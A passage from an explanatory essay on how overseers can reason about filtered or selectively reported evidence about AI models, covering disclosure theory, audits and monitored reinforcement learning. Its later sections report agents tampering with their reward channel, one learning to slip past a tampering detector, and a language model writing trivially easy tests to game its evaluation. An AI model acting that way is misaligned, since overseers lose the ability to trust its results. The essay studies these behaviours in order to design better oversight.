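where $f(d)$ is the share of cases with outcome $d$. The overseer can therefore learn from the number of cases shown, as long as it has some idea how many the developer collected. Suppose good and poor versions are equally common, and developers collect up to 1,000 cases, most often around 500. Gao's formula then gives these probabilities for a record that looks good (taking the distribution of cases collected to be a symmetrical triangle):

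| Cases shown | Chance that the version is good |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 333 | 31% |
| 400 | 40% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 600 | 73% |
| 667 or more | 100% |

The last row is certain because a developer with a poor version would have needed at least 1,000 cases. At the other end of the table, a small record that looks perfect lowers the chance of a good version from 50% to 31%. Few developers collect so little data, so a short record is more likely to be what remains of a longer one. This is unfair to honest developers who could collect only 300 cases. Gao shows that they are trusted less because other people delete data.

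The developer can mislead the overseer this way only because the overseer doesn't know how many cases the developer collected. If the overseer knows that the developer collected 900 cases but receives only 600, it can tell that some were deleted, even if those 600 look good. Gao notes that once the overseer knows the amount of data, every attempt to mislead it fails, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

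An overseer can also use the factor $r$ to choose a test. Suppose good models solve 50% of the problems in some category and poor ones solve 5%. Imitating a good model then takes at least ten times as much data. Gao proves that only the largest such ratios affect how far the reporter can mislead the overseer, so adding more kinds of outcome to a test gives no extra protection unless one of them separates good from poor models more sharply.

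With more than two levels of quality, a worse model can be easier to disguise than a better one. Gao adds a medium version of the rain algorithm, which is right 65% of the time and misses rain in only 5% of cases. Its developer has 45 missed-rain cases out of 900. A good version misses rain in 10% of its cases, so the developer can imitate only 450 of them, while the poor version's developer can imitate 600.

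Gao's results describe very large data sets, in which each outcome occurs almost exactly as often as expected and the developer knows how good its model is. When the data set is small, a developer can more plausibly attribute odd proportions to chance.

### Are people sceptical enough?

The theory assumes that overseers draw the right conclusion from what they don't see, but people in experiments do so only partly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback, so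 withholding bad news was a reasonable choice.

Farina and colleagues tested selection as well as concealment in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. The yellow urn had the reverse proportions, from 10% A to 45% D. A sender saw the urn's colour and $N$ random draws from it, and could show a receiver up to $K$ of those draws. The receiver then stated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that number was higher, and receivers earned more on average when it was accurate.

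Both players knew $N$, and it matters a great deal. If the sender can show one ball and always shows the best one, a receiver should respond like this:

| Balls drawn | Chance of red after seeing an A | Chance of red after seeing a B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 50% | Almost zero |

With 50 draws, almost any sender can find an A to report, so an A is almost no evidence about which urn it came from. If a sender reports a B after ten draws, that is evidence against the urn being red, since a red urn would almost certainly have produced an A.

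Selected evidence can still be informative. For senders who can show three balls, the theory predicts a correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess of 0.70 with three draws, 0.85 with ten and 0.24 with 50. Three As are easy to find among ten balls from the red urn, but ten balls from the yellow urn include them only 7% of the time. Three As from a moderate pool are therefore good evidence of a red urn, but when the pool is very large, senders with either urn can usually find them.

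The next table shows what senders did in the last 15 of 30 rounds. Farina and colleagues graded each letter from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and counted an empty place as a D. Showing balls at random would give an average grade of 2.5.

| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Places filled | Average grade shown | Grade predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
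| 50 | 1 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

Senders often left places empty when they had no choice of balls, but filled nearly every place with good letters when they had plenty to choose from. An overseer who checks only for missing results would therefore find almost nothing wrong in the cases with the most selection.

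Senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best letters when the urn was red but withheld them when it was yellow. So people sometimes withhold favorable evidence because they don't want to deceive, but an overseer can't count on a company or a trained model to do the same.

Receivers rightly became more sceptical as $N$ grew, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the game. Their mistakes were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, but selection caused more error overall because it happened much more often. Receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, and overseers usually know less.

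### What people miss when nobody is trying to fool them

Excessive trust in the reporter may not be the main cause of these mistakes. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found similar mistakes when the filter was a computer with no motive, following rules that participants knew. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, with a minimum of three, and left out the rest. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

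In one task, a participant who guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was

$$\frac{150+110+150+110+70+70}{6}=110.$$

The median answer was 120. In a control group, the screen showed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the median answer was exactly 110, so people could do the arithmetic when the missing numbers were filled in.

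Enke scored answers from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. The selected group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. But most people with a consistent method either got the calculation right or ignored the missing numbers completely, so an overseer who hears that people correct for "about half" of the selection shouldn't expect a typical rater to correct for half.

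Practice on six earlier tasks, with feedback after each round, didn't reduce the neglect. That seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding about feedback. The difference may be that Enke's participants had a harder calculation to learn from, since he also found that people neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic was more complicated. A note on the screen reminding participants of the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half. Many of them apparently hadn't thought about those numbers at all.

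In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had one or two attributes they could disclose. They revealed more unfavourable information when they had two, because they thought a receiver who saw only one would be suspicious about the other. Receivers didn't in fact become more suspicious. A developer that publishes a good coding score and omits the safety score may benefit from the same lack of suspicion.

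### Language models as receivers

Researchers know much less about how AI overseers respond to a reporter who wants a particular conclusion. The closest evidence comes from a study of bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as choosing the best second-hand listing while avoiding a scam, or deciding which of four code changes to merge. A second model, which knew the right answer, offered suggestions and had an aim that the model being tested couldn't see.

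The models solved about 71% of tasks without advice and 91% with helpful advice. Malicious advice reduced their success by an average of 40.6 percentage points, to about 31%. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

The models could usually recognise bad advice when asked. In a variant of the experiment, each model rated the suggested action from −1 to 1, and every model's average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues then built software that uses such ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's value, and follows the adviser only when that estimate compares well with the model's own ability. This restored performance under malicious advice to about its level without advice, and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

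There were only 24 tasks, four of them in web navigation, so the figures for individual models are rough. The malicious adviser was also free to mislead in any way, whereas the clever arguer has to tell the truth. Robinson and colleagues describe a study closer to the question of motives, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models accounted well for a speaker's incentives in controlled tests, but less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

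AI overseers may also filter their own evidence. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested this with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up" and tries only 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 will keep hearing "yes" even if the rule is just "numbers going up". To discover the mistake, they have to try a triple they expect not to fit.

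The researchers ran eleven set-ups, using some models both with and without extended reasoning. Most models mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more tended to find the rule less often. The six set-ups with extended reasoning found the rule 42% of the time on average. Prompts to consider opposites, or to work out a rule for the failures as well, raised this to about 56%. But asking for a rule for the failures lowered the average for models without extended reasoning from 19% to 13%, so a developer should test such a prompt on its own grader before relying on it.

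Neither experiment on models included the case overseers most need to understand, a reporter who never lies but leaves things out, so they don't show whether an AI grader would read a developer's silence as 0.5 or 0.24. A developer could easily find out by giving its grader the urn game, since the correct answers are simple to calculate. But a grader that solves the urn problem might not apply the same reasoning to a real test report, since Robinson and colleagues' models could identify bad advice and still followed it.

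### Ask how much there was to choose from

The most useful question to ask a motivated reporter is usually how many results it had. In the urn game, the answer changes the probability after seeing an A from 82% to 50%, and in the rain example it reveals that cases were deleted. For leaderboard scores, the question is how many variants were tested, which was missing in the cases *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. For a coding agent, it's how many times the agent ran the tests before pasting a successful log.

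The total should come from a source that the reporter can't edit, such as the log of the server that ran the tests. It should also count abandoned attempts, because a developer that stops a test when the early results look bad has dropped data, just like one that deletes the results afterwards.

Requiring a certain number of results is a poor substitute. Farina and colleagues point out that forcing senders to fill all $K$ places has almost no effect when $N$ is much larger, because senders fill them anyway. Their simulations suggest that the rule can have mixed effects even when there is nothing to select from, because deception-averse senders were informative when they stayed silent.

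### Fix the reporting plan before the results exist

An overseer can do better by agreeing with the developer in advance on which results the developer will report. If the plan names ten tests and a date, the developer can't replace a bad result with a better one from an eleventh test. The overseer then has good reason to believe that all ten results exist, which supplies the premise the unravelling argument was missing. In Dye's model, if there is a 99% chance that the developer has a result, silence is worth only 0.09.

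Another option is to invite someone with the opposite aim. Yudkowsky says that two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as good as one curious inquirer, which is the theory behind courtroom trials. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows that how well this works can depend on how the two sides share the available space.

Suppose one team wants to release a model and another wants to hold it back. Each has ten test results from the same source, two 9s and eight 4s, so the true average is 5. If each team gets half the space and can fill it as it likes, the first shows only 9s and the second shows only 4s. An overseer that simply averages what it sees gets 6.5, because the 9s carry as much weight as the 4s despite being rarer.

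Now suppose each result has its own place, with a weight fixed before anyone sees the results, and a team that withholds a result leaves that place empty. The first team shows its two 9s and the second shows its eight 4s. The average is

$$\frac{2\times 9+8\times 4}{10}=5,$$

which is correct, even though both teams hid everything that hurt their case and the overseer made no correction for it.

Cao and Sun prove that this works in general for large pools if both sides draw from the same kind of evidence and get equal weight. If their evidence differs in kind, equal weights may give the wrong answer, and the right weights can depend on the truth the overseer is trying to discover. The estimate is also less precise than one based on all 20 results. The rules also need enforcing, because a team that can add new tests or move the weight of an empty place to a favourable result can again choose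 its best evidence. Moving even a little weight this way can cause errors that no fixed weighting removes.

A test plan proposed in advance can still be biased if the developer already knows how the model will do on the tests. A developer that has privately run 50 tests can propose the ten with the best results. The overseer should therefore choose the tests itself, or include some that didn't exist when the developer trained the model.

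### Read the gaps

Before opening a report, an overseer can list what the developer would have included if the model were good, then mark each item as present or missing. This makes the missing results explicit, much as Enke's reminder did. An AI grader may also benefit from having missing results listed as "not reported" in its prompt, but this needs testing.

The next step is to estimate how likely it is that each missing result exists. Suppose a developer agreed to report ten tests scored from 0 to 1, and publishes eight with an average of 0.70. The overseer thinks that there's a 90% chance that the developer has each result. If the tests are independent and every score was equally likely beforehand, each gap counts as 0.24, and the estimate for all ten is

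$$\frac{8\times 0.70+2\times 0.24}{10}=0.61.$$

Scores on different tests are usually correlated, so eight good results make it more likely that a missing result would also have been good. An overseer with data on similar models should use that data instead of a uniform prior. It should also ask why the results are missing. If server logs show that an outage stopped both tests before they produced any scores, each missing score counts as 0.50 and the estimate rises to 0.66. If the developer decided not to run the tests, the overseer needs to ask what results the developer expected.

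## Collect data about the filter itself

An overseer who doesn't know the filter can often collect feedback that didn't pass through it. In the running example, users had 10,000 conversations with a chatbot in a week, gave 160 a thumbs up and 200 a thumbs down, and left the rest unrated. Those counts alone are consistent with any satisfaction rate from 1.6% to 98%. Collecting feedback on a few hundred randomly chosen conversations can narrow that range to a few percentage points.

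### Audit a random sample

Suppose the developer draws 400 of the 10,000 conversations at random, asks the users whether they were satisfied, and gets an honest answer from all of them. If 320 say yes, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}}=0.02.$$

The 95% interval runs from 76% to 84%. The audit also reveals κ, because the κ rule works backwards once the overseer knows the share of satisfied users:

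$$\kappa=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{D}{U}=4\times\frac{200}{160}=5.$$

Given chance variation in the audit and in the week's ratings, κ could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 6.9. The developer should use all 360 ratings for this calculation, because only about 14 of the audited conversations would already have a rating, which is too few to compare the rating habits of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

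Knowing κ makes the ordinary ratings useful between audits. If the next week brings 240 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down, the estimate is 89%, and the uncertainty in κ gives a range of 85% to 92%. The developer needs a new audit whenever the buttons, the users or the mix of topics change. In the deployment with the 34% score, Morandi and Viswanathan report selection factors above 28 to 1 between types of interaction, so a single κ may not fit every topic. But 400 conversations spread over 18 topics leave only about 22 each, which makes the standard error within a topic about 8.5 points.

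Random ratings are much more accurate than volunteered ones. The 360 volunteered ratings give a naive score of 44%, which is 36 points too low. An estimate from one conversation drawn at random is typically off by 40 points, so the volunteered ratings are about as accurate as a single random one.

Milder selection also does a lot of damage. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues for samples in which every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection, and notes that complaints, flags and reviewers' attention often determine which conversations a human grader sees. In its simulated biased sample, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be picked as the others. The correlation between selection and the outcome was only 0.029 when the sample covered 5% of the responses. The resulting bias, in standard deviations of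 the outcome, is

$$0.029\times\sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.05}}=0.13.$$

A random sample of about 60 has a typical error of that size. With 10,000 responses, the 500 in the biased sample would therefore be about as informative as 60 random ones.

The developer could also ask trained raters to read the 400 transcripts, which avoids the problem of users who don't reply. But raters can judge only the answer, and can't see whether the user was pleased or whether the advice worked. Raters may also not give honest ratings, so the audit still needs safeguards such as known-answer items. They shouldn't see the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it could sway them.

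### Stretch the audit, and look for rare failures

An AI grader can score all 10,000 conversations cheaply, and the audit can then measure the grader's bias. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this approach, which comes from *two-phase sampling*. The full set gives a precise but biased estimate, and a small hand-labelled set is used to measure that bias so it can be subtracted.

Suppose the grader marks 88% of all conversations as satisfactory. In the audit, 9% of conversations are ones the grader approved but the user disliked, and 1% are ones it rejected but the user liked, so its approval rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting those 8 points gives 80%, as before, but the standard error falls from 2 points to about 1.5. A plain audit would need about 680 conversations to be as precise. If the grader were no better than guessing, subtracting its bias would make the estimate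 less precise than the audit alone.

Rare failures are harder to estimate from a random sample. In the paper's example, 13% of job postings have some property, and the automatic labeller misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on those few records. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations contain a dangerous answer, an audit of 400 would find about four. If an audit of that size found none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 75 conversations a week.

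The developer can sample more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose 1,000 conversations in which the user repeated a question contain 70 of the 100 dangerous answers. Drawing 200 conversations from this group and 200 from the other 9,000 would find about 15 dangerous answers instead of four. But when each group is weighted by its size, the standard error of the estimated total only falls from about 50 to about 40. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group that looks harmless, where the audit would find fewer than one dangerous answer on average.

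### When part of the audit goes unanswered

Users ignore surveys too. Suppose 300 of the 400 users reply and 240 of them were satisfied. Reporting 80% again would assume that the 100 who didn't reply resemble those who did. The share among all 400 could be anywhere from 60% (240/400), if all 100 were dissatisfied, to 85% (340/400), if all were satisfied. These limits put κ between 1.9 and 7.1. The audit has its own filter, but its 25-point range is much narrower than the original 96-point range.

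With sampling error included, the range is about 55% to 88%. The developer could spend more effort in several ways.

| Next step | What the developer would then know |
|---|---|
| Audit 1,200 more conversations, with the same reply rate | Between 58% and 87%, including sampling error |
| Remind all 100 silent users; 60 reply and 36 are satisfied | Between 69% and 79%, before sampling error |
| Pick 25 silent users at random and get replies from all; 15 are satisfied | An estimate of 75%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 81% |

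The larger audit is the worst use of money because it reduces only the sampling error and does not narrow the 25-point gap. The 25 interviews do well because each one represents four silent users, so the estimate for the 400 is $(240+4\times 15)/400=75\%$. They would need much more effort per person, such as a phone call or a payment, and would have to reach nearly everyone. If five of the 25 still refuse, they represent 20 of the original 400, and a 5-point gap remains.

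Users who answer late may also rate a response differently than they would have at the time, for example because they have since found out that it was wrong. Late ratings help the developer learn whether the advice worked, but they make κ harder to estimate, because κ concerns how users felt when they decided whether to click.

Before collecting any of this data, the developer should check whether it could change the decision. If release requires 50% satisfaction, the developer doesn't need more data, because the whole range of 55% to 88% is above that threshold. If release requires 70%, following up with the silent users is worthwhile.

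### Ask at random moments

Developers often request ratings only after a particular event, such as a completed task, and so collect none from users whose task failed. They can avoid this by showing the request at random times.

The timing of feedback requests can bias the result. Suppose half of all conversations last 5 minutes and satisfy 90% of users, while the other half last 20 minutes and satisfy 50%. The true average is 70%. Requests for feedback that appear at random times of day will land in a long conversation four times as often as in a short one, so if everyone replies, the measured average is 58%. To correct this, the developer should choose a conversation at random first and then a moment within it, or give each response from a long conversation a quarter of the weight of one from a short conversation. Requests that appear only at the end of a conversation miss dissatisfied users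 who leave early.

When a developer asks random users for feedback, some won't reply, but the developer can learn about them by varying the request. Suppose half of the requests, chosen at random, offer a small reward. Without the reward, 30% of users reply and 85% of the replies are positive. With it, 60% reply and 80% of the replies are positive. For every 100 people asked, the reward brings in 30 more replies, of which $48-25.5=22.5$ are positive. So about 75% of the replies from users who needed the reward are positive, compared with 85% from those who reply without it.

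This calculation assumes that the reward doesn't discourage anyone from responding or make the answers more favorable. It also leaves out the 40% who didn't respond even when offered the reward. If nothing more is known about them, overall satisfaction lies between 48% and 88%. The trend suggests that they are even less satisfied, but they could just be busy.

### Keep what the filter discards

Developers discard some of the feedback they receive under rules about disagreement, suspected spam or privacy. Logging these removals takes little effort and makes this part of the filter almost fully known.

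Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each pair containing one flattering answer and one candid one, and the pipeline drops 100 pairs because the raters disagreed too much. The flattering answer won 70% of the remaining pairs. If the pipeline kept no record of the dropped pairs, the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 63% to 73%. If it kept a log showing that the flattering answer won 40% of the dropped pairs, the developer can calculate that the overall rate is 67% and see that the rule made flattery look more popular than it was.

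A useful log records the rating, the rule that removed it and the stage of removal. The rule matters because a disagreement rule depends on the rating, while a server fault probably doesn't. If privacy prevents the developer from keeping the text, a count and a reason are still useful. The log should also distinguish conversations that a reviewer approved from those that nobody reviewed. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) warns that human review usually covers a small, selective share of outputs, and that treating the rest as negative causes severe bias. In the running example, a team that counted only complaints as failures would report a 2% failure rate when the real rate was 20%.

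Sometimes a filter acts before anyone has produced a rating, as when a classifier decides which conversations to send to reviewers. The rejected conversations then have no ratings to log. The developer can send a random 1% of them to reviewers anyway to find out what the classifier is leaving out.

### A learner that can't always see its reward

All of these methods assume a developer outside the model. A model that learns from its own ratings has to decide how to act while ratings are missing, and it can sometimes act in ways that let it see more of them.

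Researchers study this with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard framework, a *Markov decision process*, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent sees every reward. A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a monitor with its own states and actions. At each step $t$:

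- The agent takes an environment action, such as moving left, and a monitor action, such as asking to see its reward.
- The environment produces a reward $r^E_t$, and the monitor produces a reward $r^M_t$, usually a small cost for being watched.
- The agent always sees $r^M_t$. In place of $r^E_t$ it sees $\hat r^E_t$, which is either $r^E_t$ itself or a blank, written $\bot$.

The monitor may hide a reward but never falsifies it, which is the assumption of honest reporting again. The agent's aim is to make the expected value of

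$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\left(r^E_t+r^M_t\right)$$

as large as possible, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula contains the true reward $r^E_t$, so a hidden reward counts as much as a visible one. If a supervisor goes home, good work is still good work.

Many learning algorithms explore by *optimism*. They start with a high estimate of the value of anything untried, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is disappointing. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails. An agent stands near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the right end. It can see a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer one and skips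 the button. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its estimate, and it keeps taking the small coin forever.

Their remedy separates exploring from earning. The agent keeps count of how often it has tried each action in each state, and picks the least-tried combination as its goal. It heads for that goal if

$$\frac{\log t}{N}>\bar\beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has tried that combination and $\bar\beta$ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it does whatever looks best. Since $\log t$ grows slowly, the agent explores less and less but never stops completely. It will eventually push the button even though pushing looks like a waste.

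Parisi and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid non-zero rewards half the time. To see rewards under the others, the agent had to ask and take a penalty, push a button, find the available expert or complete a sequence of steps. Across 100 runs per setting, only their method found the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Optimism worked best when the world was predictable and every reward was visible, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse behaviour.

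### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Exploration can't help if no action reveals the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which might be a treasure chest or another snake. Both possibilities produce the same observations, so no amount of experience will show which is true.

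An optimistic agent would go left forever, because its estimate includes a bonus that shrinks only when it sees a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent assume the lowest possible reward for anything whose reward it has never seen, so it takes the gold even if the treasure chest was on the left. As with worst-case bounds, this gives the best guaranteed result across the worlds the agent can't tell apart.

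Caution creates its own problem, because an agent that expects the worst from unseen rewards won't go looking for them. The algorithm sets aside some episodes just for looking. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of seeing it on the next attempt as at most

$$1-e^{-b/n},$$

where $b$ sets how sure it wants to be. With $b=3$, this limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. The agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear, but not after the first few blanks.

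The method beat the earlier one from Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. In one task, the agent had to reach a treasure chest while avoiding squares that carried a large penalty it could never see. The new method learned to avoid them, while the old one kept visiting them because its initial random guess about their value never changed. The new method still succeeded when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was switched on, though it learned more slowly. Telling the agent in advance how this monitor worked cut the steps it needed by about 30%, which is a direct measurement of the value of knowing the filter, although in a very small environment.

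An assistant that assumed the worst about everything unseen could not be useful, since most situations are new in some respect. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used a neural network to predict the missing rewards from similar cases. Their agent waters plants in a simulated room. When being watched carried a penalty, the agent learned to water well and then stopped asking to be watched. Agents that counted a hidden reward as zero kept asking all the time despite the penalty, because watering appeared to earn nothing when they weren't watched.

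In another version, the agent saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It still watered the plants properly in the right half, although the rewards there were formally unknowable. When the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a penalty that the agent never saw, the agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants.

To make the agent more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same data and had the agent plan for the least favourable of ten drawn at random. The ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode on average, and the cautious agent watered it about a fifth as often. Both still watered the familiar plants. The average of four is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8), and even the ordinary agent hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar kinds.

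A learner can also ask people about gaps in its knowledge. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot checks which aspects of a task its human teacher neglected. If someone has shown it how to carry coffee past a laptop but paid little attention to the distance from people, the robot offers two paths that differ in that distance and asks which is better. It also tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions, and a user study found that targeting the questions and explaining them each helped. The method is weakest at the initial check, because a robot that wrongly decides that distance from people is irrelevant has little reason to ask about it.

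### When the learner can change its own feedback

The monitor in these experiments always reported accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and lets the reward the agent observes in a state differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score.

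They prove that without some limit on the corruption, no agent can do well. Any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption differs so that the observations are identical. The agent behaves the same in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. As far as the robot can tell, the shower reward might be false, but so might the reward for baking a cake.

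Knowing that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that reasons about the true reward does almost as badly as possible. The agent fails because it can learn about a state only while it is in that state, so all its evidence about a corrupt state comes from that state itself.

Their solution is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another, for instance from a person's evaluation of a recorded situation. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe, or by majority vote from more than $2q$ different states (three are enough when $q = 1$).

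Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned this into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating given at that step. In standard training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers on half of the steps regardless of which action it asks about, so each rating rises by 5 on average. Working then earns 6 and tampering earns 5, so the agent learns to work.

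Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
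| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table also train the agent to maximize only the current step's rating, which accounts for most of the improvement. Decoupling reduces tampering to the level of an agent that has nothing to gain from it. The detector worked on agents that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time.

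The proof requires tampering to raise every rating by the same amount. Flattery might come close to this by putting a user in a generous mood, but persuading the user of an opinion would not, because it raises the ratings of answers that share that opinion. The overseer must also be able to judge actions that the agent never took. In the experiment, a trained network did this in place of a person.

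Later work focuses on multi-step plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on one step at a time, and has the overseer rate how useful each step looks for the future without waiting to see the result. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the model had nothing to gain from making its later evaluation easy, so it got lower scores in training but wrote better programs.

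MONA doesn't help when a single answer gets undeserved approval, so it doesn't prevent flattery. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought those systems couldn't yet do much harm.

A model can skew its feedback without touching the channel, because it writes the answers that people compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. An AI judge, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers on quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the other didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%.

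The researchers built this model to misbehave, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a link arises by itself. But a random audit wouldn't find anything wrong with the ratings, since all of them are honest and none is missing. Comparing two answers that say much the same thing, one with the keyword and one without, does expose the problem, though the model would never have produced such a pair. On these pairs, the judge preferred the answer without the keyword 79% of the time, while the reward model trained on the skewed data preferred the one with it 77% of the time.

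### What each method costs and misses

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A few hundred interviews or reviews | Rare failures, and faults that raters can't see |
| Follow-up of silent users | Far more effort per answer | People who never reply |
| Randomly timed requests | Interrupted users | People who ignore the request |
| Log of discarded feedback | Storage and privacy safeguards | Opinions that nobody submitted |
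| Exploring to see hidden rewards | Deliberately poor actions while learning | Rewards that no action reveals |
| Decoupled approval | Judging actions that the agent didn't take | Tampering that favours particular answers |
| MONA | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee | Undeserved approval for a single step |

A developer with a small budget should start with the log, because ratings can't be recovered once they are deleted. The random audit should come next, with some money set aside to follow up with people who don't answer. In the example, 400 short surveys and 25 long interviews gave an estimate within about 6 points, while another 1,200 short surveys would have left a range almost 30 points wide. It is harder to budget for an agent that explores on its own, since a deliberately poor action is harmless in a simulated corridor but may harm someone when the agent works for real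 users.

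## When reasoning about the filter is too hard to compute

The filters so far have been simple enough to describe with a few numbers, such as κ. But in the full Bayesian treatment, the overseer must consider every process that might have produced the reports. In 2020, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that this can be impossible to compute, however fast the computer. In his argument, the speaker never lies, and the listener can even work out what the speaker will say next.

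### Four properties that conflict

Demski considers a listener who hears a series of statements and updates by Bayes' rule. Let "claims$_t$ X" mean that the speaker says X at step $t$. The listener would ideally have four properties:

- *A rich hypothesis space.* The listener is open to many kinds of speaker. For every set of statements that a computer program could list one by one, the listener gives some probability above zero to the speaker listing that set.
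- *Belief that the speaker is honest.* The listener assumes honest reporting, so $P(X\mid\text{claims}_t\,X)=1$ whenever $P(\text{claims}_t\,X)>0$.
- *Minimally consistent beliefs.* The listener needn't know everything that follows from its beliefs, but it avoids outright contradiction: $P(X)+P(\text{not }X)\le 1$.
- *Computable beliefs.* Some program can take any statement X and work out $P(X)$, as accurately as anyone asks, in a finite time.

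Demski claims that no Bayesian listener can have all four. He presents this as a theorem or conjecture and sketches a proof.

### The speaker who lists theorems

The sketch uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all the theorems that follow from these axioms by working through every possible proof. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the speaker is running this program.

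1. The listener's hypothesis space is rich, so $H$ has some probability at the start, say 1 in 1,000. If the speaker's statements keep matching the program, and each match is twice as likely under $H$ as otherwise, eleven matches raise $H$ to about 67%.
2. Under $H$, every theorem $T$ appears at some definite step. The listener must therefore be at least 67% sure that the speaker will claim $T$ at that step.
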